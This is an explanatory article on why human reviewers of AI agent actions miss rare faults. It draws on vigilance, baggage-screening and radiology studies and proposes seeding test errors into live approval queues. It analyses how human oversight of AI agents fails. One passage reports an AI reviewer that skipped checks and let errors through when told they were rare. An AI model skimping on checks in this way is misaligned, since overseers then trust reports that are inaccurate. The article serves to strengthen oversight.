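FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon*, a trade-press report, describes an experiment in which people watched simulated surveillance video from several cameras for two hours. They missed about 45% of threats when two appeared and 25% when 25 appeared. Most of the missed threats were blatant, such as someone brandishing a knife. The task resembles watching an agent work, because the evidence passes by whether or not anyone is looking. But at an approval prompt, the request stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between older studies of vigilance and medical screening,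 where the image stays until the expert moves on.

The effect could be smaller for approvals than for pictures, because a sentence saying that a file contains raw invoice rows is harder to overlook than a faint shadow on an X-ray. But it could also be larger, because a person searching a picture for a tool knows what to look for, whereas a reviewer has to consider many kinds of fault, each rarer than faults in general. If one action in a hundred is faulty, perhaps one in a thousand goes to the wrong recipient.

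*The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* suggests that the rarity of each kind of item matters. The researchers analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for 78 illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may explain some of the gap.

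If an experimenter plants faults in 1% of actions and every fault is a payment of the wrong amount, reviewers would soon learn to look at the amount. They may therefore catch a higher share of the faults than reviewers in an office where the faulty 1% includes six kinds of error.

### Are the misses just hasty clicks?

Someone who has answered "no" a hundred times may press "no" again even as they realise the answer is "yes". Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, tested whether such slips explain the prevalence effect. Twenty people looked for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Half of them could reverse their previous answer by pressing a key during the next picture.

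| Prevalence | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

At 2% prevalence, people who could correct their answers initially missed 27% of the tools, much like the other group, but then reversed most of those misses without being told they were wrong. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that low prevalence causes misses mainly by making people respond too fast, and that researchers might safely use more targets in experiments if people can correct their answers. If this were also true of approvals, a catch rate measured at 50% prevalence would apply to real work once reviewers had an undo button.

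Later experiments count against this conclusion. Letting people take back an answer did not remove the effect when they searched for guns and knives in realistic baggage images, a harder task than finding a hammer among toys. Fleck and Mitroff themselves doubted that haste explained misses in radiology, because their participants took less than three seconds per picture, whereas radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. The volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues took a median of 16 to 39 seconds per request, depending on the screen, so most of their misses were probably not slips of the finger either.

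Hasty clicks may still cause misses when a reviewer faces dozens of short prompts in a row. An office could hold each approved email for ten seconds so the reviewer can cancel it. An experiment on that office's reviewers should include the same delay and record both the first answer and the final one. The difference between the two would show how many misses were due to hasty clicks.

### Three other explanations

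Reviewers who don't click by mistake can still miss more faults when faults are rare. They may need stronger evidence before rejecting, look at less of the evidence, or stop paying attention. These would look different in the case of report.csv:

| Explanation | What the reviewer does | What the experimenter would see |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter criterion | Sees the raw rows but assumes the auditor needs them | The reviewer opened the file and rejects fewer sound requests too |
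| Less searching | Approves after reading the file name | The reviewer opens fewer files and approves faster |
| Waning attention | Opens the file while thinking about something else | The reviewer opened the file but can't say what was in it |

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments in which people raised fewer false alarms, as well as catching fewer targets, when targets were rarer. This is what one would expect if they applied a stricter criterion for saying "yes". Very common targets have the opposite effect. In *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, Schneier quotes the abstract of a study in which 98% of the bags in a simulated baggage search contained a target. People raised more false alarms but didn't give the very frequent "yes" answers any faster, so readiness to say "yes" can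 change without people rushing.

Eye-tracking studies in the same review show that people also look at fewer objects when targets are rare. But getting them to look longer has not solved the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the picture a person had not yet looked at. Filming people made them find more targets overall but did not reduce the effect of prevalence. Splitting the search into two smaller ones didn't help either (Kunar, Rich and Wolfe, 2010, *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*).

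The effect did disappear in one experiment that Becker and colleagues describe, in which researchers asked people to pick the item that most resembled a target instead of asking whether a target was present. But when other researchers then asked "Is it a target?", the effect returned. So in that task people could find the right item but hesitated to call it a target. If approval works in the same way, asking "Which step is most likely to be wrong?" would help reviewers find the fault, but they might still approve the action.

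The evidence on waning attention is newer and less settled. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed results from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a coloured letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or something else.

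People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, particularly in the 10% group. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, prevalence did little to improve most of their statistical models' predictions of who missed a target. Dewis and colleagues conclude, more cautiously than their paper's title suggests, that prevalence probably affects misses partly through mind wandering and partly in other ways.

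Even this conclusion may be too strong, because the researchers measured mind wandering but didn't control it. They withheld feedback so that people wouldn't blame an error on wandering thoughts. But Fleck and Mitroff's participants often noticed their misses without feedback, and someone who has just noticed a miss may be more likely to answer "I was thinking about something else".

The choice of screen depends on which explanation applies. Highlighting the relevant steps could help reviewers who search too little, and shorter sessions could help those whose attention fades. Neither is likely to help much if reviewers see the evidence but give the agent the benefit of the doubt.

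### How strict should a reviewer be?

When faults are rare, a reviewer is right to need more evidence before calling a request faulty, because even one that looks odd is more likely to be sound. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks they saw a flying saucer but probably didn't.

Signal detection theory can tell us how strict the ideal reviewer would be. Let *p* be the prevalence, and suppose that the evidence in front of the reviewer is β times as likely to come from a faulty case as from a sound one. Rejecting is worthwhile if

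*p* × β × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false rejection

The ideal reviewer starts to reject where the two sides are equal. Solving for β and taking logarithms gives

ln β = ln[(1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a false rejection / cost of a miss)]

*c* = ln β / d′

The second formula, which again assumes equal spreads, converts the required strength of evidence into a value of *c*.

Take a reviewer with a d′ of 1.77, the value for the consequence view in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. The table shows how many faults this reviewer should catch to keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, with the false rejection rate in brackets:

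| Prevalence | Both errors cost the same | A miss costs 3 times as much | A miss costs 99 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% (19%) | 93% (40%) | Over 99% (96%) |
| 10% | 36% (2%) | 60% (7%) | 99% (68%) |
| 1% | 4% (0.03%) | 14% (0.2%) | 81% (19%) |

If a miss is as bad as a false rejection, the ideal reviewer catches only about 4% of faults at 1% prevalence, despite being just as skilled and careful as one who catches 81% at 50% prevalence. At 1% prevalence, the ideal *c* is 0 only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false rejection. So a low catch rate on rare faults doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. An office has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false rejection before it can say whether its reviewers are too lenient.

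People seem to adjust much less than they should under the formula. Going from 50% to 1% prevalence should raise ln β by 4.6 if the costs stay the same. The radiologists' error rates imply a rise of about 0.7. The comparison is rough because they may have judged the costs differently in the laboratory, where nobody's health was at stake. But if they had adjusted fully, they would have missed far more than 30% of the cancers in the clinic.

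People may also bring expectations into an experiment. With the conventional prompt, the volunteers in the approval experiment had a β of about 2.6. This would be ideal for someone who considered both errors equally bad and expected 28% of the requests to be faulty, but 50% were. The volunteers may have assumed that agents are usually right, or disliked blocking legitimate work.

### When checking pays

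The ideal criterion takes the evidence as given, but reviewers also decide how much evidence to look for. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this choice. In the model, a reviewer who checks for longer is more likely to find a fault, but each extra minute helps less than the one before. If finding a fault takes κ minutes on average, repairing it takes *R* minutes and missing it costs *D* minutes of later work, then checking pays only when the prevalence is above

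break-even prevalence = κ / (*D* − *R*)

Above this point, the best checking time and the resulting catch rate are

checking time = κ × ln(prevalence / break-even prevalence)

catch rate = 1 − break-even prevalence / prevalence

In Lijo's example, finding a fault takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it costs ten hours. The break-even prevalence is then about 0.85%:

| Prevalence | Best checking time | Catch rate |
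|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes | 98% |
| 10% | 12 minutes | 92% |
| 1% | 50 seconds | 15% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% |

In the model, the catch rate falls from 98% to 15% only because searching for a fault that probably isn't there is a poor use of time. The modeled reviewer never gets tired or makes a careless decision.

Lijo tested some of the model's predictions, but the reviewer was an AI checking figures in financial briefs. It was told that looking up a line took three minutes and that an uncaught error would waste ten hours, so checking all nine lines was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error. When told that 2% of briefs contained an error, the AI reviewer checked nothing in three out of four briefs. At 5% it checked every line in about half of the briefs, and at 10% or more it checked every line in all of them. It rarely checked only some of the lines, whereas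 the model predicts that checking time rises gradually as errors become more common.

In a second test, an AI reviewer missed errors when it was misled about how common they were. Errors appeared in 30% of the briefs, and the reviewer let none through when it was given the true rate. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the briefs, always because the reviewer hadn't looked at the line that would have exposed the error. A person whose agent has been right for months may make the same mistake after an update makes the agent worse, though Lijo points out that the experiment provides no direct evidence about people.

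The model also leaves out false rejections, which can cost more than the reviewer's time. In the invented office, a missed fault costs $60, a needless rejection $20 and a reviewer's time 50 cents a minute. With the consequence view, a decision takes about 33 seconds, or 28 cents. If false rejections cost nothing, reviewing would save money once about 0.6% of requests were faulty. Including them brings the cost of reviewing to $3.11 per sound request and raises the break-even share of faulty requests to about 6%. Below that share, approving everything unread would be cheaper than having reviewers who reject as readily as the volunteers did.

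### Ten thousand actions at one per cent

Suppose an office reads that reviewers with the consequence view caught 75.8% of faults and rejected 14.2% of sound requests, and installs it for an agent that takes 10,000 actions, 100 of them faulty. In the first row below, both rates stay the same. In the second, reviewers become stricter about what they call faulty, by as much as the radiologists did, with no loss of skill. In the third, they become as strict as an ideal reviewer who considers missing a fault and rejecting a sound request equally bad.

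| Reviewers' behaviour | Faults caught | Faults missed | Sound actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the experiment | 76 | 24 | About 1,400 |
| As much stricter as the radiologists | About 62 | About 38 | About 690 |
| Ideal with equal costs | About 4 | About 96 | 2 or 3 |

In the first row, only about 5% of rejections are justified, compared with 84% in the experiment. The reviewers and the screen are the same, but there are 99 sound actions for every faulty one, so even a modest false rejection rate produces far more false rejections than justified ones.

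The catch rate in the first row is also the least likely to last. Reviewers who stop 1,400 sound actions will hear complaints from colleagues waiting for the work, and will discover that their objections are nearly always wrong. They will probably start to approve more actions, and the catch rate will fall. The estimate of 76 catches is therefore probably too high, though nobody has measured by how much.

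Comparisons between screens may hold up better than the catch rates themselves when faults are rare, but that depends on why one screen did better. The consequence view helped reviewers tell faulty requests from sound ones, which should still be useful when faults are rare. It also made reviewers more willing to reject requests, and that effect could disappear once they have seen a few hundred sound requests in a row.

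### Testing reviewers on rare faults

The obvious solution is to run the experiment at 1% prevalence. But seeing 50 faults would then take 5,000 decisions, or some 46 hours at 33 seconds each. At 50% prevalence, the same 50 faults take less than an hour. There are three ways to deal with this:

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Long sessions at 1% | Closest to a job that consists of approving actions | Very few faults per hour |
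| One late fault per person | Each person meets the fault after a long run of sound cases | Needs many people |
| Two or more higher prevalences and a fitted trend | Needs far fewer decisions | The trend may not continue down to 1% |

The experimenters could run long sessions in which ten people each judge 500 requests, five of them faulty, over 4.6 hours. Anyone who finds the first fault may search harder for the next, and everyone will get tired. This is a fair test if reviewers in the office also approve requests for hours at a time. If they see 20 requests a day between other tasks, the experiment would measure fatigue they never experience. Spreading the session over several weeks would be more realistic, but more participants would drop out.

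In the second design, each person judges 100 requests in about 55 minutes, and the only faulty one comes in the last third. A comparison group sees the same faulty request in the same place, but half of the requests before it are also faulty, so the two groups differ only in what they saw earlier. To learn about more than one kind of error, the experimenters should rotate several faulty requests across people.

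Each person contributes one decision to the comparison, so the experimenters don't need to correct for several decisions by the same reviewer. They would need about 165 people in each group to detect a drop in the catch rate from 76% to 62% with 80% power. The low-prevalence group would also provide more than 16,000 decisions on sound requests, enough to estimate the false rejection rate well. But the experimenters couldn't estimate d′ for individual reviewers, because nobody sees more than one fault at low prevalence.

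The experimenters also have to decide what to tell participants about how common faults are. Participants who hear nothing may guess that an experiment about approving requests contains many bad ones, and may take a long time to stop expecting them. Telling them that faults are rare would bring their expectations closer to an office worker's, but it wouldn't remove the effect, since both the students who classified blood cells and Fleck and Mitroff's participants knew when targets would be rare.

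The third design relies on a regular relationship between prevalence and misses. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* reports that it is logarithmic, which would mean that each fivefold drop in prevalence adds about the same number of percentage points to the miss rate. Fleck and Mitroff's results can test this because their prevalences fell fivefold at each step, from 50% to 10% to 2%. Without corrections, the miss rate was 10% at 50% prevalence and 19% at 10% prevalence. The trend therefore predicts 28% at 2% prevalence, close to the actual 31%. With corrections, the first two miss rates were 4% and 10%, so the trend predicts 16%, but the actual rate was only 10%. A fitted trend can therefore be close or clearly wrong, even within the same experiment.

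Extrapolation also magnifies chance errors. Suppose an experiment collects 100 independent decisions on faulty requests at 50% prevalence and another 100 at 10%, with miss rates of around 30%. Each rate has a margin of error of about nine points. Extending the line to 1% prevalence increases the margin to about 25 points, so if the predicted miss rate is 45%, the true rate could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. This margin assumes that the relationship is logarithmic, which may be wrong.

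The late fault is probably the best way to estimate how many faults reviewers catch when only 1% of actions are faulty, because it measures the response to a rare fault directly and most people can finish the session in an hour. A fitted trend is more useful for checking whether prevalence matters at all with a particular screen. If reviewers catch 76% of faults at 50% prevalence and only 55% at 10%, the office already knows it can't rely on the 76% figure.

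## Planting test errors in a working approval queue

In live seeding, an office mixes test cases with known answers into the requests its reviewers handle every day. The reviewers know that some requests are tests, but not which ones. A laboratory session can imitate rare faults, but its reviewers know they are in a study.

Airports have long tested screeners with fictitious weapons. There is less official advice on testing people who review AI systems. *Human review*, part of the AI audit guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), mentions "mystery shopping exercises" in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information, presumably to see whether they give in. This is similar to planting faulty requests but narrower, and the ICO lists it under "options to consider", separately from the ways to meet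 its expectations.

Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, suggests that companies using AI insert errors from time to time, record whether reviewers notice, and share the results anonymously with the team. The article gives no data on how well this works.

### Six steps for a live test

An office planting test errors first chooses a seeding rate, the share of requests that are tests. At a rate of 2%, a reviewer who decides on 20 requests a day would see a test every two or three days and take about a year to see a hundred. A higher rate gives results sooner but makes the queue less like the ordinary one. The software should insert tests at random times, because reviewers would soon notice a test that came every Monday morning.

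The office then has to make the tests look like real requests. It can copy past requests and change one step in each, taking the same precautions against odd wording and contradictions as in an experiment. But reviewers at work may still recognise a test, for example because they know that the supplier closed last year or find that the invoice isn't in the accounting system. Some of the tests should contain no error, because otherwise anyone who recognises a test knows to reject it. Error-free tests also let the office measure false rejections.

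The most important step is to make sure that an approved test can't run. The reviewer has to see an ordinary payment request, so the safeguard must be in the software that carries out approved actions. This software should check every request against a list of tests and block any that are on it. If it can't read the list, it should run nothing. As a second safeguard, the test can use an account number that the bank would reject and an attachment with invented figures. The test should also be separate from the agent's current work, because an agent that received the approval might carry on as if it had paid the supplier.

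The software records the reviewer's decision, how long it took, what evidence they opened and what kind of error the test contained. Immediately after the decision, it shows the reviewer that the request was a test and, if they missed the error, where the evidence was. Without this immediate notice, someone who has just rejected a strange payment may phone the supplier about it.

Finally, somebody has to act on the results. If most reviewers miss an error in a file they have to click to open, the office should improve the approval screen before it retrains anyone. If one reviewer keeps missing errors that the others catch, training that reviewer makes more sense.

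### Fictitious weapons in real luggage

The best-known example of live seeding is threat image projection (TIP) at airports. In June 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration would soon use TIP at checkpoints. Officials hoped it would make security staff more diligent and record their responses. Artificial events served the same two purposes in air-defence radar.

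The system adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The officer who inspects the images, called a screener, presses a button when they suspect a threat and immediately learns whether it was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the image again with the fake threat removed; otherwise, staff search the bag.

The original 2015 version of the EU's aviation security regulation, on EUR-Lex, allows TIP to replace screeners' regular classroom or computer training if the library has at least 6,000 images showing at least 1,500 different threat articles. An office couldn't build a library that large by hand, but it would still need many cases, because it can't send the same faulty invoice to ten reviewers who talk to each other.

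*Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses the results. Local security directors check them every month, and screeners who fall below a target must retrain. TSA may replace images that nearly everyone detects, and it reassesses those that screeners often miss in case they are unrealistically difficult. But nearly 14% of airports reported no results in fiscal year 2013, partly because older machines couldn't upload them automatically. TSA also hadn't analysed the national results for trends that could improve training.

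Tests during normal work can show how performance changes over a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of TIP data in which screeners began to detect fewer threats after ten minutes when their workload was high.

### How much a screener's score reveals

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system was meant to add a threat image to 2.9% of bags.

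The researchers first estimated the scores' reliability, which is the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences and not chance. They did this by dividing each screener's tests into two halves and comparing the results. Reliability grew with the number of tests as a standard formula predicts:

*r*₂ = *k* × *r*₁ / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*₁]

Here *r*₁ is the reliability of the original set of tests and *r*₂ is the reliability of a set *k* times as large. About 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. Fifty threats would give 0.54 and 200 would give 0.82, by the formula.

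Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally over 0.9, if the score has consequences for the person. Reaching 0.9 would have taken 357 tests per screener in the first half-year and 728 in the last, more than any screener had. An office reviewer's score from a hundred tests a year is therefore useful for comparing teams or screens, but too imprecise to justify discipline. If the reviewer catches 75 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 66% to 82%.

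The number of tests needed rose because average scores climbed to around 90% or higher, which left little difference between screeners. The screeners may have improved, or they may have grown familiar with the images. The system also didn't provide a usable false alarm rate, so the researchers couldn't calculate d′ or *c*.

To test whether TIP scores predict how well screeners detect real objects, the researchers compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items past the screeners. The screeners caught 79% of these items, and the odds of a catch rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in TIP score. However, screeners detected a larger share of the projected threats than of the real items, so a TIP score of 90% doesn't imply that a screener would stop 90% of real weapons.

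The scores are therefore more useful for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real threats get through. They also don't show that TIP makes screeners better at finding real threats, because the study had no comparison group without TIP.

### Why projected threats are easier to find

Threats projected into X-ray images of baggage sometimes look unrealistic. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports how 51 screeners rated 600 images from an airport. In 17% of the images, the threat seemed to be in an impossible place, such as passing through the heel of a shoe. In 15%, it seemed to lie at an odd angle to the objects around it. The screeners thought 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. They found at least one of these problems in 34% of the images.

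To measure how much the visual flaws helped, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger showed 83 other screeners the images with and without the projected threats (*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, 2025). Threats at an odd angle were easier to detect, and they estimate that screeners would miss 6.5 percentage points more of these threats without the flaw. About one image in six had this flaw, so removing it everywhere would raise the airport's overall miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Threats in impossible places were no easier to detect, possibly because a screener notices the problem only after finding the threat.

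The choice of bag made a bigger difference. The detection rate was about 10 points lower when the researchers left out images of uncluttered bags. A terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag, so the ordinary score overstates performance even if the image itself looks perfect.

The same could happen with an agent's requests. An office may word its test cases perfectly but put most of the errors in short requests with one attachment, while the agent makes most of its real mistakes in long tasks with many files. Matching the length and complexity of the tests to the tasks where the agent goes wrong may matter more than perfecting the wording.

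### An experiment on a medical labelling platform

Planting test errors can also change how people review. Epping and colleagues, who reanalysed the student data on blood cells, also ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether white blood cells were cancerous.

Two-thirds of the images were ordinary work, for which participants received no feedback. In every group, 20% of these were cancerous. The other third were feedback images, mixed in at random. Participants learned the right answer after each one, and only their results on these images decided who won prizes of up to $30. The researchers varied whether 20% or 50% of the feedback images were cancerous, and whether participants gave a yes-or-no answer or a probability.

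When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, participants missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells in their ordinary work and wrongly flagged about 10–15% of the non-cancerous ones. When 50% were cancerous, participants missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. The work images were equally likely to be cancerous in both cases, so the feedback images had changed how people judged them. This suggests that people needed less evidence to call a cell cancerous, though they may not have become better at telling the cells apart.

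There are at least two possible reasons. The extra cancerous cells among the feedback images raised the overall share that participants saw from 20% to 30%. And since only feedback images counted towards the prizes, participants had an incentive to judge every image as if it had a 50% chance of being cancerous. The experiment can't separate these effects, but an office that rewards reviewers for catching planted errors would create both.

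Asking for probabilities made little difference to individual error rates when 20% of the feedback images were cancerous. It helped more when the researchers combined nine people's answers for each image. Combined yes-or-no answers missed about 28% of cancerous cells, and averaged probabilities missed far fewer. A vote would count someone's 40% estimate of cancer as a "no", losing the doubt that an average includes.

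The researchers also used the feedback images to correct the probabilities:

ln[*f* / (1 − *f*)] = α × ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] + β

Here *p* is the stated probability and *f* is the corrected one. The researchers chose α and β to fit the images with known answers. After they corrected each person's probabilities and then the averages, the combined judgements missed only about 9% of cancerous cells, with about 3% false alarms.

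Correcting each person's answers without combining them raised individual misses to 58%. This is probably because a well-calibrated probability of something rare often stays below 50%, so a 50% cutoff misses it. An office could use a lower cutoff. With the earlier costs of $60 for a missed fault and $20 for a needless rejection, rejecting is worthwhile once the probability of a fault exceeds 25%. Few offices can have nine people review each request, but even one reviewer could give a probability, which the office could correct using the planted cases.

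### A score for a queue with tests in it

Tests can make reviewers more likely to reject requests, so the measured catch rate describes the queue with the tests in it. Suppose the office whose agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of them faulty, adds 200 faulty test requests. Reviewers now see 300 faults in 10,200 requests, almost three times the natural share, and get feedback on most of those faults. If they catch 150 of the 200 tests, their catch rate on planted errors is 75%, but they may well catch a smaller share of faults once the tests stop.

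The office can't use planted errors to measure the catch rate in a queue that has none, but it can compare seeding rates. It might randomly assign some reviewers a rate of 2% and others 0.5%. If the 0.5% group catches clearly fewer of the same test errors, the catch rate without any tests is probably even lower. An office that plans to keep testing has less need to know this, because its reviewers will still be working with the tests and may still benefit from them.

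### Estimating how many real errors got through

Planted errors can also help estimate how many natural errors reviewers missed, which is what Harlan Mills used them for in software. Suppose reviewers find *s* of *S* planted errors and *n* natural ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the share found should be about the same for both:

*s* / *S* ≈ *n* / *N*, so *N* ≈ *nS* / *s*

where *N* is the total number of natural errors. If reviewers catch 28 of 40 planted errors and 14 natural ones, there were probably about 14 × 40 / 28 = 20 natural errors, and the reviewers missed six. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the true number of misses anywhere from about zero to 13.

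If planted errors are easier to find than natural ones, the estimate of missed errors is too low. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones. The 14 natural errors they found would then be 40% of 35, so they missed 21. The formula would still give six, and nobody could detect the mistake from the test results.

Even a small difference in difficulty between planted and natural errors can distort the estimate. Suppose there are 100 natural errors, and reviewers catch 79 of them and 90% of the planted ones. The formula then gives a total of about 88 natural errors, which implies nine misses when there were 21. If reviewers find no natural errors, the formula gives a total of zero however many there were.

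The office can check the estimate by having someone thoroughly re-examine a random sample of the approved requests, as Coney also recommends. This is slow when faults are rare. If reviewers approve 8,500 requests and 24 of them are faulty, a sample of 1,000 will contain about three faulty ones. But the faults found this way are the agent's own errors, so the result doesn't depend on how realistic the planted ones are.

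### Objections from reviewers and managers

Reviewers may feel that their employer is trying to trick them. Asking for their consent only partly solves this, because few people feel free to refuse their employer. It would be fairer to announce the tests in advance, explain who will see the results, and let reviewers challenge a test they think is wrong. Sharing only team results, as Coney suggests, makes the tests less threatening, but reviewers who need help must still get their own results privately.

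Tests also take time from real work, though at 33 seconds each, the 200 tests would take less than two hours. Making reviewers too suspicious may cost more. If the tests raise the false rejection rate by one percentage point, reviewers will block 99 more of the 9,900 sound actions, which costs almost $2,000 at $20 each. Catching ten more of the 100 natural faults would save only $600 at $60 each. At these rates, testing would pay for itself only if a missed fault cost more than about $200. An office should therefore monitor rejections of real requests as closely as catches of planted errors.

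Reviewers may also learn to spot tests instead of faults. The airport evidence is fairly reassuring. Screeners at the airport that supplied the images detected 88% of projected threats. Only about one image in six had the odd angle that made threats easier to find, so screeners must have found most of the threats without that clue. The office can retire old tests and ask reviewers after each test whether they had recognised it as a test.

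Telling people which items were tests creates a related danger. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may think a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no projected threat. Similarly, a reviewer who rejects a request and sees no test message might think the request was fine. The rejection should stand until somebody has investigated the request.

Managers can undermine the tests too, especially if they are judged on the score. They might choose easy cases or warn their staff. TSA had a related problem with covert tests that local staff ran at their own airports. When a contractor ran the same kind of test at 40 airports, screeners did worse, which suggested that the local pass rates had been too high. According to GAO, TSA officials suspected that the local tests hadn't stayed secret. One smaller airport struggled to find testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. An office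 can reduce this risk by having someone outside the team write and schedule the tests, and by keeping the score out of the manager's bonus.
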